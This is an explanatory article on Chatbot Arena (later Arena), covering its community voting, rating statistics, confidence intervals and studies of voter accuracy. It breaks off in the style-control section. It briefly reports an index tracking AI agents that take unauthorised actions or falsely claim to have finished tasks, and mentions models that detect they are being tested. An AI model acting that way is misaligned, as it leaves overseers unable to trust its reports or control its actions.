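# Community voting as an evaluation method for foundation models: Chatbot Arena and its adaptation to expert domains

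## What is community voting, and how did Chatbot Arena turn it into a benchmark?

Community voting evaluates AI models by having many people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into a ranking. People use the method mainly for foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and can serve many tasks, and especially for language models, which produce text. A *battle* is one comparison, consisting of a question (or a conversation), two unnamed models and a vote. An *arena* is a platform that ranks models by votes on battles.

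The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, a free public website. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues in the research collective LMSYS opened it in April 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Since April 2025, a dedicated company has run it. The company also uses the name Arena in its documents, so the least ambiguous names are "Chatbot Arena" for the platform and "the Arena company" for its operator.

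### One battle, step by step

Voters can ask about any topic, so one may request a poem and the next help with a database query. In *Chatbot Arena*, their paper describing the method, the site's founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons for this: people have more reason to visit if they get free answers to their own questions, and those questions are closer to everyday use. To check the variety, the founders used a clustering algorithm to group the questions by topic. It produced 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only about 1% of the questions.

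Many of the everyday questions this freedom allows are too easy to separate a strong model from a weaker one. Chiang and colleagues took samples of 30 questions from several clusters and had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4, also from OpenAI, against those of Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat. (All three models date from 2023.) GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. An overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models.

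After the voter sends the question, the site picks two models at random and shows their answers side by side, without names. Hiding the names keeps the voter's opinion of a company from influencing the vote. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it if it mentions the model's maker, so the founders discarded conversations containing words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI".

A voter who is undecided after the first two answers can keep asking questions, and the same two models answer each one until the vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Few people asked many follow-up questions in the early data, where conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The early rankings therefore mostly reflected first answers, and measured much less of how a model handles correction or a long exchange.

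In the founders' design, the voter ends the battle by pressing one of four buttons: one for each answer, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". A vote for one of the two answers is a *decisive vote*. The other two buttons are for people who cannot choose and would otherwise have to guess or leave without voting. A tie may mean that both answers are excellent, whereas "both are bad" means that neither is adequate. In the usual arena, both kinds of vote count as draws, which adjust the ratings of both models, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025).

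Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Arena doesn't define "better" for them, so they can weigh accuracy, tone, length and layout however they like.

The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not affect the ranking, and the site draws a new pair of models even if the voter stays in the same chat. Votes also do not count in side-by-side mode, where users pick two models by name. In direct mode, the user chats with one chosen model and traditionally has nothing to vote on.

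That last rule now has an exception. Since March 2026, the Arena company has turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May 2026 it has counted the resulting votes (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Users may skip the vote, and the company keeps only decisive votes from these battles. The questions are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. In these battles, voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that gave the earlier replies. The company estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. Ordinary battles avoid the second bias because both models start from an empty conversation.

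### Why people compare answers and do not mark them

Chatbot Arena asks people to vote between two answers rather than mark each one, say from 1 to 10. Chiang and colleagues decided against marks because it is difficult to hold a large and changing group of users to one marking scheme. Suppose a strict reader gives two answers 4 and 6, and a generous reader gives the same answers 8 and 9. Averaging those marks mixes the quality of the answers with the strictness of the readers, whereas both readers would cast the same vote. Voting is also less work than marking, which matters on a site that depends on unpaid visitors.

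However, a vote doesn't measure how good either answer is in absolute terms. A narrow win counts as much as a decisive one, and a model can lead an arena even when many of its answers are wrong, if its opponents do worse.

Comparison also suited a field in which new models appeared every week. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that presented the first results, listed three properties that a ranking by comparison should have: it should work for many models even when nobody can collect enough votes on every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order. The first is hard to achieve because fifty models form 1,225 possible pairs, and the 427 models in the text ranking of November 2026 form 90,951.

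A rating system gives each model one score, so two models that were never paired directly can be compared through the opponents they share. LMSYS first used the Elo rating system from chess and later replaced it with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one strength score per AI model from all the votes together.

### What fixed tests miss

After the success of ChatGPT, research groups and companies released one open-source language model after another in early 2023. There was no good way to tell which made the best assistant, and the method grew out of this problem. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very hard to write one that judges a letter or a travel plan. LMSYS had faced the problem with its own model, Vicuna. It had used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna's answers, but this gave it no way to rate a growing number of models and add new ones with little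 extra effort.

Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks along two dimensions. The first is whether the questions are static (a fixed list) or live (new ones keep arriving). The second is whether responses are evaluated against a known correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth, or by human preference, which some benchmarks approximate with an AI judge.

| | Known correct answers | Human preference, real or approximated |
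|---|---|---|
| **Static questions** | MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GSM-8K (mathematical word problems) | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval (open questions, with an AI judge) |
| **Live questions** | Weekly programming contests such as Codeforces, annual exams | Chatbot Arena |

When the founders wrote, most evaluation fell into the top left cell, partly because such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them. Their first weakness is that they need an answer key, which rules out open-ended tasks where several answers are good or where the user discovers what is needed only during the conversation. A definitive answer is hard to establish for many complex tasks, and some have none.

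The other weakness is contamination. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text may include published tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new ones. Live questions offer some protection because developers can't know in advance exactly what users will ask.

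Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and finds that roughly 75% of each day's questions differed significantly from every question asked on earlier days. Greetings made up much of the rest. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, but a developer could still train a model on the kinds of question that visitors tend to ask.

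In 2026 the Arena company added another argument, that a fixed test stops working once a model detects that it is being tested. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes the claim from the company's funding announcement. The company earns its money from evaluation, so it has a financial interest in the argument.

Live voting is harder to repeat than a fixed test such as MMLU, which a laboratory can rerun overnight with the same questions for every model. In an arena, both the questions and the voters change from battle to battle. Votes also can't be checked against an answer key, so the results depend on the voters' judgment.

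### From nine models to 427

The first ranking covered the week from 24 April to 1 May 2023 and used about 4,700 votes on nine open models. Vicuna-13B, the hosts' own model, came first with 1169 points. Koala-13B, from another Berkeley group, followed with 1082, and a model from Stability AI came last with 858. Voters did not know which answer came from Vicuna, which somewhat reduces the suspicion raised by the hosts' own model winning.

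All nine models still appear near the bottom of the text ranking. In the version of 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026), Vicuna-13B ranks 393rd of 427 and the other eight rank between 415th and 427th. The only change in their relative order is that the models from OpenAssistant and Alpaca, third and fourth in 2023, have swapped places. So a week of votes sorted these models much as the later ranking does, though the two rankings are not independent if the later one still includes the early votes.

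Chiang and colleagues report that by January 2024 the platform had collected 243,329 votes on 50 models from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three votes per person. Earlier collections drew on fewer people. A widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic held more conversations, 338,704, but they came from 143 people and were all in one language. Chatbot Arena's users wrote in 149 languages, but 77% of the conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%.

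The platform began accepting images in June 2024, according to the encyclopaedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. In September it moved to its own website to give it more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It later added an arena for building web applications, and by late April 2025 LMArena (2025) reported more than three million votes. Rankings for web search and video followed in August 2025. Within the text arena, separate categories rank the models on only some of the questions, such as those about coding.

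In November 2025 the company added an "Expert" category and eight occupational ones, including medicine and law. "Expert" refers to the questions, which the company selects as the 5.5% that demand the deepest and most specific reasoning. The people who asked the questions still cast the votes, whether or not they have training in the field.

LMArena makes some of its data public. In July 2025, for example, it released 140,000 conversations collected in the text arena since April (LMArena, 2025). A newly public model enters the ranking once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

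When the site took the name Arena in January 2026, it counted more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. By the middle of the year it had passed 10 million monthly visitors and totals of 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, according to its chief executive and co-founder (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). The text ranking is based on far fewer votes, 9,241,799 as of 22 November 2026. The 82 million votes cover the whole platform, including its image, video and coding arenas, so that total does not show how well supported any single ranking is.

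### The limits that the founders stated

Chiang and colleagues named three limits of Chatbot Arena in 2024. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, and so not a representative sample of users. The questions came from a chat website and might not resemble the work that companies and specialised professions give to such models. The votes also measured helpfulness but not safety.

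The audience has grown since then. Arena's FAQ now mentions students, developers and everyday users as well as enthusiasts and researchers, but it gives no breakdown by occupation, and the voters are still self-selected volunteers. The founders' remark was an expectation rather than a survey result, so these documents don't show how far the mix has shifted.

Votes measure safety poorly, because a person who asks for something harmful may prefer a model that supplies it to one that rightly refuses. The company has added other measurements alongside the votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking by factual accuracy from July 2026 and, from 8 October 2026, an Alignment Index for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The index tracks whether agents take unauthorised actions, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. It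 partly fills the gap, but it uses records of agents at work rather than votes, so the votes still measure safety no better than they did in 2024.

The remaining limit, specialised work, is harder to remove within a public arena. The occupational categories group questions about fields such as medicine or law, but the company does not ask voters for credentials. In its FAQ, it presents openness to everyone as a strength and says it wants evaluation to reflect lived experience, "not just expert opinion". That is reasonable for a recipe or a birthday speech, since the person who asks is the best judge of what they wanted. But someone who asks about a drug interaction may be asking because they don't know the subject, and may not notice if one of two fluent answers is dangerously wrong. Expert arenas try to address this by taking votes from people trained in the field of the question. SciArena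 turned to researchers in 2025, and MedArena to clinicians.

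## How are pairwise votes turned into a ranking?

To rank hundreds of models, an arena has to combine millions of votes into one score per model. Chatbot Arena did this with Elo ratings until December 2023, when it switched to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles

An Elo rating is a number of points, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a battle. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, A's expected result is

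E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, which means odds of ten to one. After the battle, A's rating changes by

K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is A's actual result, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A model gains many more points for beating a much higher-rated model than for a win the ratings already predicted. The constant K scales these changes.

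Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one of two battles. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. These ratings imply a 54.6% chance that A wins the next battle, so B's win moves each rating by 17.5 points. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If the same two battles happen in the opposite order, A ends at 1001.5 and B at 998.5, so the model that won last has the higher rating.

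Giving recent games more weight makes some sense in chess. Players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A language model usually stays the same after its release, so an old vote is as good evidence of its strength as a new one.

A small K weakens the effect of order. The site's early setting was 4, according to *You don't know LMSYS*, a blog post about its methods, and with that setting the two orders in the example differ by less than a tenth of a point. But a small K also makes new models slower to reach their proper rating. Each win adds less than K points, so with K at 4, a model that enters 200 points too low needs more than 50 wins to get there. The small effects of order also add up over thousands of battles, and the same post shows that replaying the votes in reverse produced a quite different ranking. The ranking can also depend on the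 choice of K, as Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out.

LMSYS tried to find a value of K that kept the ratings stable and still let new models rise quickly. It eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, computed Elo ratings for each order and combined the results. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they described the uncertainty of a single Elo run.

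Chiang and colleagues announced the change from Elo to Bradley–Terry on 7 December 2023, citing two differences from chess. Elo's step-by-step updates let chess players around the world keep ratings without a central record, whereas an arena has every vote in one place. Most AI models also do not change, so there is no reason to favour recent battles. The average ratings and the order of the models stayed almost the same after the switch. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which now showed clearly that new models with few votes had less certain scores.

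The ranking method assumes that a model never changes, but a company can update a model without changing its name, so the founders began to rate dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 1201 points and the June 2023 version 1152, a difference that their shared entry had hidden. The founders cautioned that voters' habits might have changed between the two periods, and that the older version had not been compared with the newest models.

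Later evidence also favors other rating systems over online Elo. Tang and colleagues took about 160,000 battles from three Chatbot Arena datasets in chronological order and predicted each result from the ratings up to that point. Elo's accuracy was a median of 3.6 percentage points below that of three other rating systems, including a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every battle.

### The Bradley–Terry model

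The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength score s_i and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as Elo's, in different units. The two methods differ in how they find the scores. Bradley–Terry rankings use *maximum likelihood*, which means searching for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If the scores give the winner of a battle a 70% chance of winning, that battle contributes a factor of 0.7, and the search maximises the product of all these factors.

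The calculation is an ordinary logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is one row of data, with a column for every model. The first model's column holds 1, its opponent's holds −1, and the rest hold 0. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression gives each model a coefficient, which is its score. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the founders set one model's score to zero and measured the others relative to it.

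At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In Elo's terms, the differences S_A − E_A add up to zero over all of a model's votes. Shuffling the votes doesn't change the result because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

The site converts the scores to the Elo scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant. The constant shifts every score equally, so a score of 1500 has no meaning by itself. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the code, which used a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting rating of 1000.

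The same regression can also estimate influences on votes other than model strength. Arena adds one term for each of the two biases in battles that begin in direct chat, so the regression estimates their effects separately and removes them from the strength scores. Style control does the same with terms for length and formatting.

### From 60 wins in 100 to a score

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, with no ties. The best-fitting chance that A beats B is 60%, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405. Multiplying this gap by 173.7 gives about 70 points.

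A hundred votes are barely enough to show that A is better, and they leave the size of its lead very uncertain. The standard error of the gap, in log-odds, is 1/√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.204. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 70 points. The true gap could lie between roughly 1 and 140 points, and A's true win rate between 50.1% and 69.1%.

Precision improves only with the square root of the number of votes. If A still wins 60%, 400 battles give an interval of ±35 points and 10,000 give ±7. For two evenly matched models, the interval after n battles is about ±681/√n points. Separating two models 5 points apart would take about 18,500 battles between them, a serious obstacle for expert arenas with few voters.

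Now suppose that A and B have never been compared directly, but each has had 120 battles against a third model, C. A won 90, so its odds against C are three to one. B won 80, so its odds are two to one. Dividing 3 by 2 gives A odds of 1.5 against B, which is again a 60% chance of winning and a gap of 70 points.

The indirect route needs more votes because the errors of both comparisons add up. These 240 battles leave an interval of about ±97 points, while 100 direct ones gave ±70. Matching those 100 would take about 470 battles against C. A real ranking combines the direct battles with all the indirect routes. It also uses battles against models it no longer lists because, as Arena explained in August 2025, these still help estimate the strength of their opponents.

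The method can place models on one scale only if a chain of battles connects every pair. Each model must also have at least one loss. If a new model has won all of its first ten battles, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best.

A harder problem arises if the results form a circle. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. Each model has won 100 of its 200 battles, so all three receive the same score. The formula then predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is 60 to 40. A single score per model can't represent results that depend on the opponent in this way.

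Chiang and colleagues derived an alternative to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula that averages the evidence over every chain of opponents leading to a model. They showed that it remains statistically valid when results form a circle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the ordinary formula is correct, the two methods give exactly the same scores. According to LMArena, the code behind the public rankings kept the ordinary formula, with optional extra terms. This code is published as a free package called Arena-Rank, which anyone can use to check the calculation on the votes that LMArena has released.

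### Ties pull scores together

The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Chatbot Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. This makes the gap between models narrower than it would be if ties were left out. If A wins 42 battles, B wins 28 and the other 30 are ties, A scores 57 out of 100 and leads by 49 rating points. Without the ties, A has won 42 of 70 battles, or 60%, and leads by 70 points.

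Excluding ties has a large effect on Arena's real ranking. In the text ranking of mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1526 points and Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, scored 1277. In Arena's version without ties, they scored 1550 and 1194. The gap grew from 249 to 356 points, and Gemini's predicted win rate against Llama rose from 81% to 89%. The top eight models kept their order. Excluding ties also removed about a third of Llama 3's votes and widened the intervals, from ±10 to ±13 points for Gemini 4 Carbon.

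Counting a tie as half a win assumes that a tie is evidence of equal strength. Tang and colleagues tested this on their three datasets, in which 30–40% of the battles were ties. They ignored ties when updating the scores but still tested how well the rating systems predicted them. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. Leaving out an equal number of battles at random brought almost no gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from using fewer votes.

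They also looked at what makes a draw likely. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, rated the questions from 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. Easy questions seem to produce draws because both models answer them well, whatever their strengths.

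This is a good reason to doubt the half-win rule, but not to discard the rankings built on it. The gains in accuracy are small. In the search dataset, for example, Bradley–Terry went from 46.3% to 47.3% correct. Tang and colleagues also updated the scores after each battle, whereas Chatbot Arena fits all the votes together. The version without ties is the better choice for estimating how often a model wins when people have a preference.

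### Choosing and weighting the pairs

A site that chooses its pairs well can learn more from the same number of votes. Chiang and colleagues proposed an active sampling rule, under which the chance of showing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its interval:

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

V is the estimated variance of the pair's results and n is the number of votes it already has. The rule favours pairs with unpredictable results and few votes. Of two equally unpredictable pairs, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400.

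The founders tested the rule on simulated votes, using strengths that they had estimated from 213,576 real ones. They measured how many votes it took to reach a given precision:

| What the votes had to estimate | Precision | Random pairs | Active sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of win rates for all pairs | 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes |
| Bradley–Terry scores | 0.3 | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes |

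Active sampling saved 35% of the votes for the table of win rates but only 5% for the scores, so it helps little with a public ranking based on scores. This is probably because each win rate depends on votes about one pair, which makes the choice of pairs important. The scores draw on every battle, so a vote on a less useful pair still helps. A precision of 0.3 is also coarse, equivalent to 52 Elo points.

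Arena's current policy for choosing models is simpler. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available models typically have equal chances of appearing, but Arena raises the chances for new and leading ones. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must include only publicly available models.

Unequal sampling can distort the scores if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the votes perfectly. In the circle where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, all three models should get the same score. But if the site shows A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, and the win rates stay the same, an unweighted fit puts A 60 points above B because A's many wins over B outweigh its losses to C.

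To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. Each battle between A and B then counts a tenth as much as a battle between A and C, and the three scores are equal again. If the formula were exactly right, weighting would only add noise to the scores.

In July 2025 the company introduced an improved weighting scheme, because new models have few votes and retired ones can't collect more. The intervals became wider and more models tied. Arena states in its policy that the weights keep the scores unbiased however the company sets the sampling probabilities. This claim is too strong for pairs that the site never shows, because weighting can't make up for missing votes. The score difference between a 2023 model and a 2026 model depends on chains of intermediate opponents, so the formula has to be roughly right for every pair in the chain.

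### How certain a score is

A *confidence interval* shows the range of scores compatible with the votes. There are two common ways to compute one for an arena.

The *bootstrap* estimates how much the scores depend on which votes happened to be collected. From a file of 100,000 votes, a computer draws 100,000 at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the scores again using the drawn votes, and repeats this many times. The range containing the middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% confidence interval.

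The *sandwich* method needs only one fit. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a regression assumes that its model is true, which is doubtful for human preferences. The sandwich formula, H⁻¹GH⁻¹, avoids this assumption. H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values, and G measures how much individual votes differ in how they would shift the scores. If votes vary more than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, G grows and the intervals widen.

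Chiang and colleagues compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals on the 213,576 votes, and the two often looked the same. The sandwich intervals were larger but more stable in small samples, and slightly smaller in large ones. The founders wrote in 2024 that they had chosen the sandwich intervals for the ranking, but according to Arena's changelog, the public rankings used the bootstrap until 23 July 2025. A closed-form formula from the same family as the sandwich then replaced it. The company found that the old and new intervals agreed closely and that the formula took a fraction of the computing time.

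In the founders' simulations, the intervals also contained the true scores as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. But the simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the test could confirm only that the calculation works.

Both methods measure how much scores could vary by chance among votes of the kind the site already collects. More votes from the same audience would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct any bias in that audience. A single score can also hide consistent disagreement between groups of voters.

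### From scores to ranks

Sorting the models by score would suggest more certainty than the votes provide. Chiang and colleagues therefore gave each model an approximate rank, equal to one plus the number of other models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. For example, if three models score 1500, 1496 and 1480, each ±5, the first two rank first because their intervals overlap. The last model ranks third because both of those intervals lie entirely above its own.

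The rule is meant to avoid ranking any model lower than it deserves. For this to hold across the whole table, every interval must contain its model's true score. That is unlikely with ordinary 95% intervals, because about 21 of 427 should miss. The founders added a correction that widens the intervals so that all of them are likely to contain the true scores at once. Because the corrected intervals are very conservative, they reported the uncorrected ones as well.

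The approximate rank favored models with few votes. A new model at 1480 ±20 would have tied for first place with a model at 1500 ±5, only because the new model's rating was so uncertain.

On 14 November 2025 LMArena announced a new way of presenting ranks. Every model now has a unique *raw rank*, its position by score, and a *rank spread*, the range from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. Arena still uses the old rule for the best possible rank. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's own lower limit. Readers can now see a wide spread next to the rank of a model with few votes.

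### Reading the ranking of November 2026

The table below shows the top five models in the text ranking in mid-November 2026 and two lower-ranked ones. The last column gives the leader's expected win rate against each model, calculated from their score gap and counting ties as half a win.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
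| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 53.2% |
| 50 | a SpaceXAI model | 1471 ±4 | 64,196 | 29–61 | 57.9% |
| 100 | a DeepSeek model | 1439 ±4 | 51,180 | 87–117 | 62.3% |

Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, which predicts that it would win 50.6% of battles between them. If the errors of the two scores are roughly independent, they combine to √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so the true gap could lie anywhere from 7 points in Argon's favour to 15 in Carbon's. Confirming a real 4-point difference would take about 29,000 battles between the two models, nearly seven times Carbon's total against all opponents.

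Carbon's interval is wider than Argon's mostly because Carbon received fewer votes. The rule of thumb ±681/√n, where n is the number of votes, gives ±10.4 points for Carbon and ±4.7 for Argon, close to the published ±10 and ±5.

Two models may differ in strength even if their intervals overlap. Argon's interval ran from 1517 to 1527 and Muse Wonder's from 1505 to 1517. Because the intervals touched, Muse Wonder's rank spread still included first place. But Argon scored 11 points higher, with a combined uncertainty of about 8 points, which suggests that it really was ahead. The rank spread is a cautious summary of the whole table, so the gap in scores is a better guide for choosing between two particular models.

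Further down, the ranks make the differences between models look larger than they are. The models ranked 50th and 100th are only 32 rating points apart, so the higher one should win about 55% of their battles. The leader would lose or tie often enough against the model in 100th place to earn only 62% of the available points. When the rating gap is near zero, each additional 7 points raises the predicted win rate by about one percentage point. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%.

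These percentages are averages over the arena's questions and voters, so they do not give the chance that the leader will answer a particular question better. If a ranking includes style control, the percentages apply to answers of similar length and formatting, and can differ from the share of votes a model actually wins.

By 22 November, Arena listed the two leaders at 1527 and 1520, which raised the first-place model's expected win rate against the second to 51.0%. Gemini 4 Neon, also from Google, had entered in third place with 1512 points. Muse Wonder dropped to fourth, although its score had risen by a point and also rounded to 1512.

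## Do ordinary voters choose the better answer?

Voters usually choose the same answer as someone who has studied both more carefully. Published agreement rates range from 68% to 86%, depending on the questions and the models, although one critic of Chatbot Arena puts agreement below 50%. A ranking can still be reliable with many mistaken votes if the mistakes are random, but it is less reliable if voters keep making the same mistake, such as preferring the longer answer whether or not it is right.

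### How the founders checked the votes

Chiang and colleagues checked votes from two pairings: GPT-4-Turbo against Meta's Llama-2-13B, and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They drew 160 battles at random, apparently from each pairing. Their wording could also mean 160 in total, but every win rate they report equals a whole number of wins out of 160.

Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

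| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of voters with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement of voters with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement between the two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

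The founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed the disagreement between experts mostly to questions without a single right answer. In one battle, for example, a user pasted a multiple-choice question about plant life cycles. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama gave the same option and explained it. A user in a hurry might prefer the first answer, while a student might prefer the one with the explanation.

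Voters agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. The founders put this gap at 5 to 10 points and attributed it mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But that estimate covers two sets of battles with very different gaps. In the Llama battles, the voters' average agreement with the experts was 14.5 points below the experts' agreement with each other. In the GPT-3.5 battles, it was only 1 point below, and the voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did.

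The agreement rates also look high partly because the models were so unequal. A person who chose GPT-4-Turbo every time would have agreed with expert 1 on about 89% of the Llama battles, well above the voters' 73%. Two judges who voted at random, but favoured GPT-4-Turbo as often as the voters and experts did, would have agreed on 67% to 75% of battles. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. It is between −0.1 and 0.4 for voters and experts, and about 0.5 and 0.2 for the two experts with each other. These values are too imprecise to show how well voters judged individual answers, because the founders do not explain how they treated ties and 160 battles leave a margin of error of about 7 points on each agreement rate.

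The test gives better support for the order of the models. Voters and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin in both pairings, but the voters' margin was smaller. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama was 81.2% among voters, equivalent to a lead of about 255 rating points, and 89.4% with expert 1, equivalent to about 370. Random mistakes would have this effect because they pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models without reversing their order.

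Graduate students with a search engine can check a date or a quotation, but they are not specialists in every subject that visitors ask about. The evidence is also limited because the models date from 2023, and a weak model's mistakes are easier to spot than a strong one's.

### Later checks with stronger models

The lowest agreement rate comes from the section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had three experts rejudge a sample of 100 battles. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few battles, the true rate could easily be 9 points higher or lower. *Search Arena* does not count the other 32% as errors, because only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from it.

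Agreement was higher on programming. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 coding sessions that users had already voted on. They ran the code from both models and had up to ten minutes per comparison. One agreed with the original voters on 80.4% of the sessions and the other on 86.0% (kappa 0.61 and 0.72), while the two programmers agreed with each other on 83.2% (0.67). The voters were about as close to the experts as the experts were to each other. Code is a favourable case because running a program often shows whether it works.

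By contrast, agreement can be very low on essay-like questions. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated specific qualities, including reasoning, organisation and writing style. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. If careful readers with clear instructions disagree this much, a voter who disagrees with an expert is not necessarily careless.

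This also makes it hard to interpret the harshest criticism of Chatbot Arena. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the subject, analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but did not explain how it chose the votes or decided which answer was better. If every vote picked a winner, then by Surge's judgment the voters did slightly worse than a coin toss, which does not fit the other checks.

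Surge AI's two examples show that voters sometimes choose answers with plain errors. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangle has nearly twice the area, which is easy to check. But two examples can't show how common such votes are.

Surge AI also claims that voters skim for two seconds and then click. *RSI Arena* (2026) tested whether its voters were paying attention by mixing in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Many of the voters were at a research conference on language models, so they were probably more attentive than the public. The checks also catch only people who barely read the answers. A voter who rejects an off-topic answer can still miss a false date in a relevant one.

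Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested this second kind of failure more directly. They had a machine write deliberately flawed answers, so they knew each answer's flaws in advance. Crowd workers, experts and language models then compared the answers. Wu and Aji found a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors, so inattentive amateurs are not the only judges who miss errors.

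### How style control works

A consistent preference for long or well-formatted answers could change the order of the models. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to estimate this preference separately from model strength. The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

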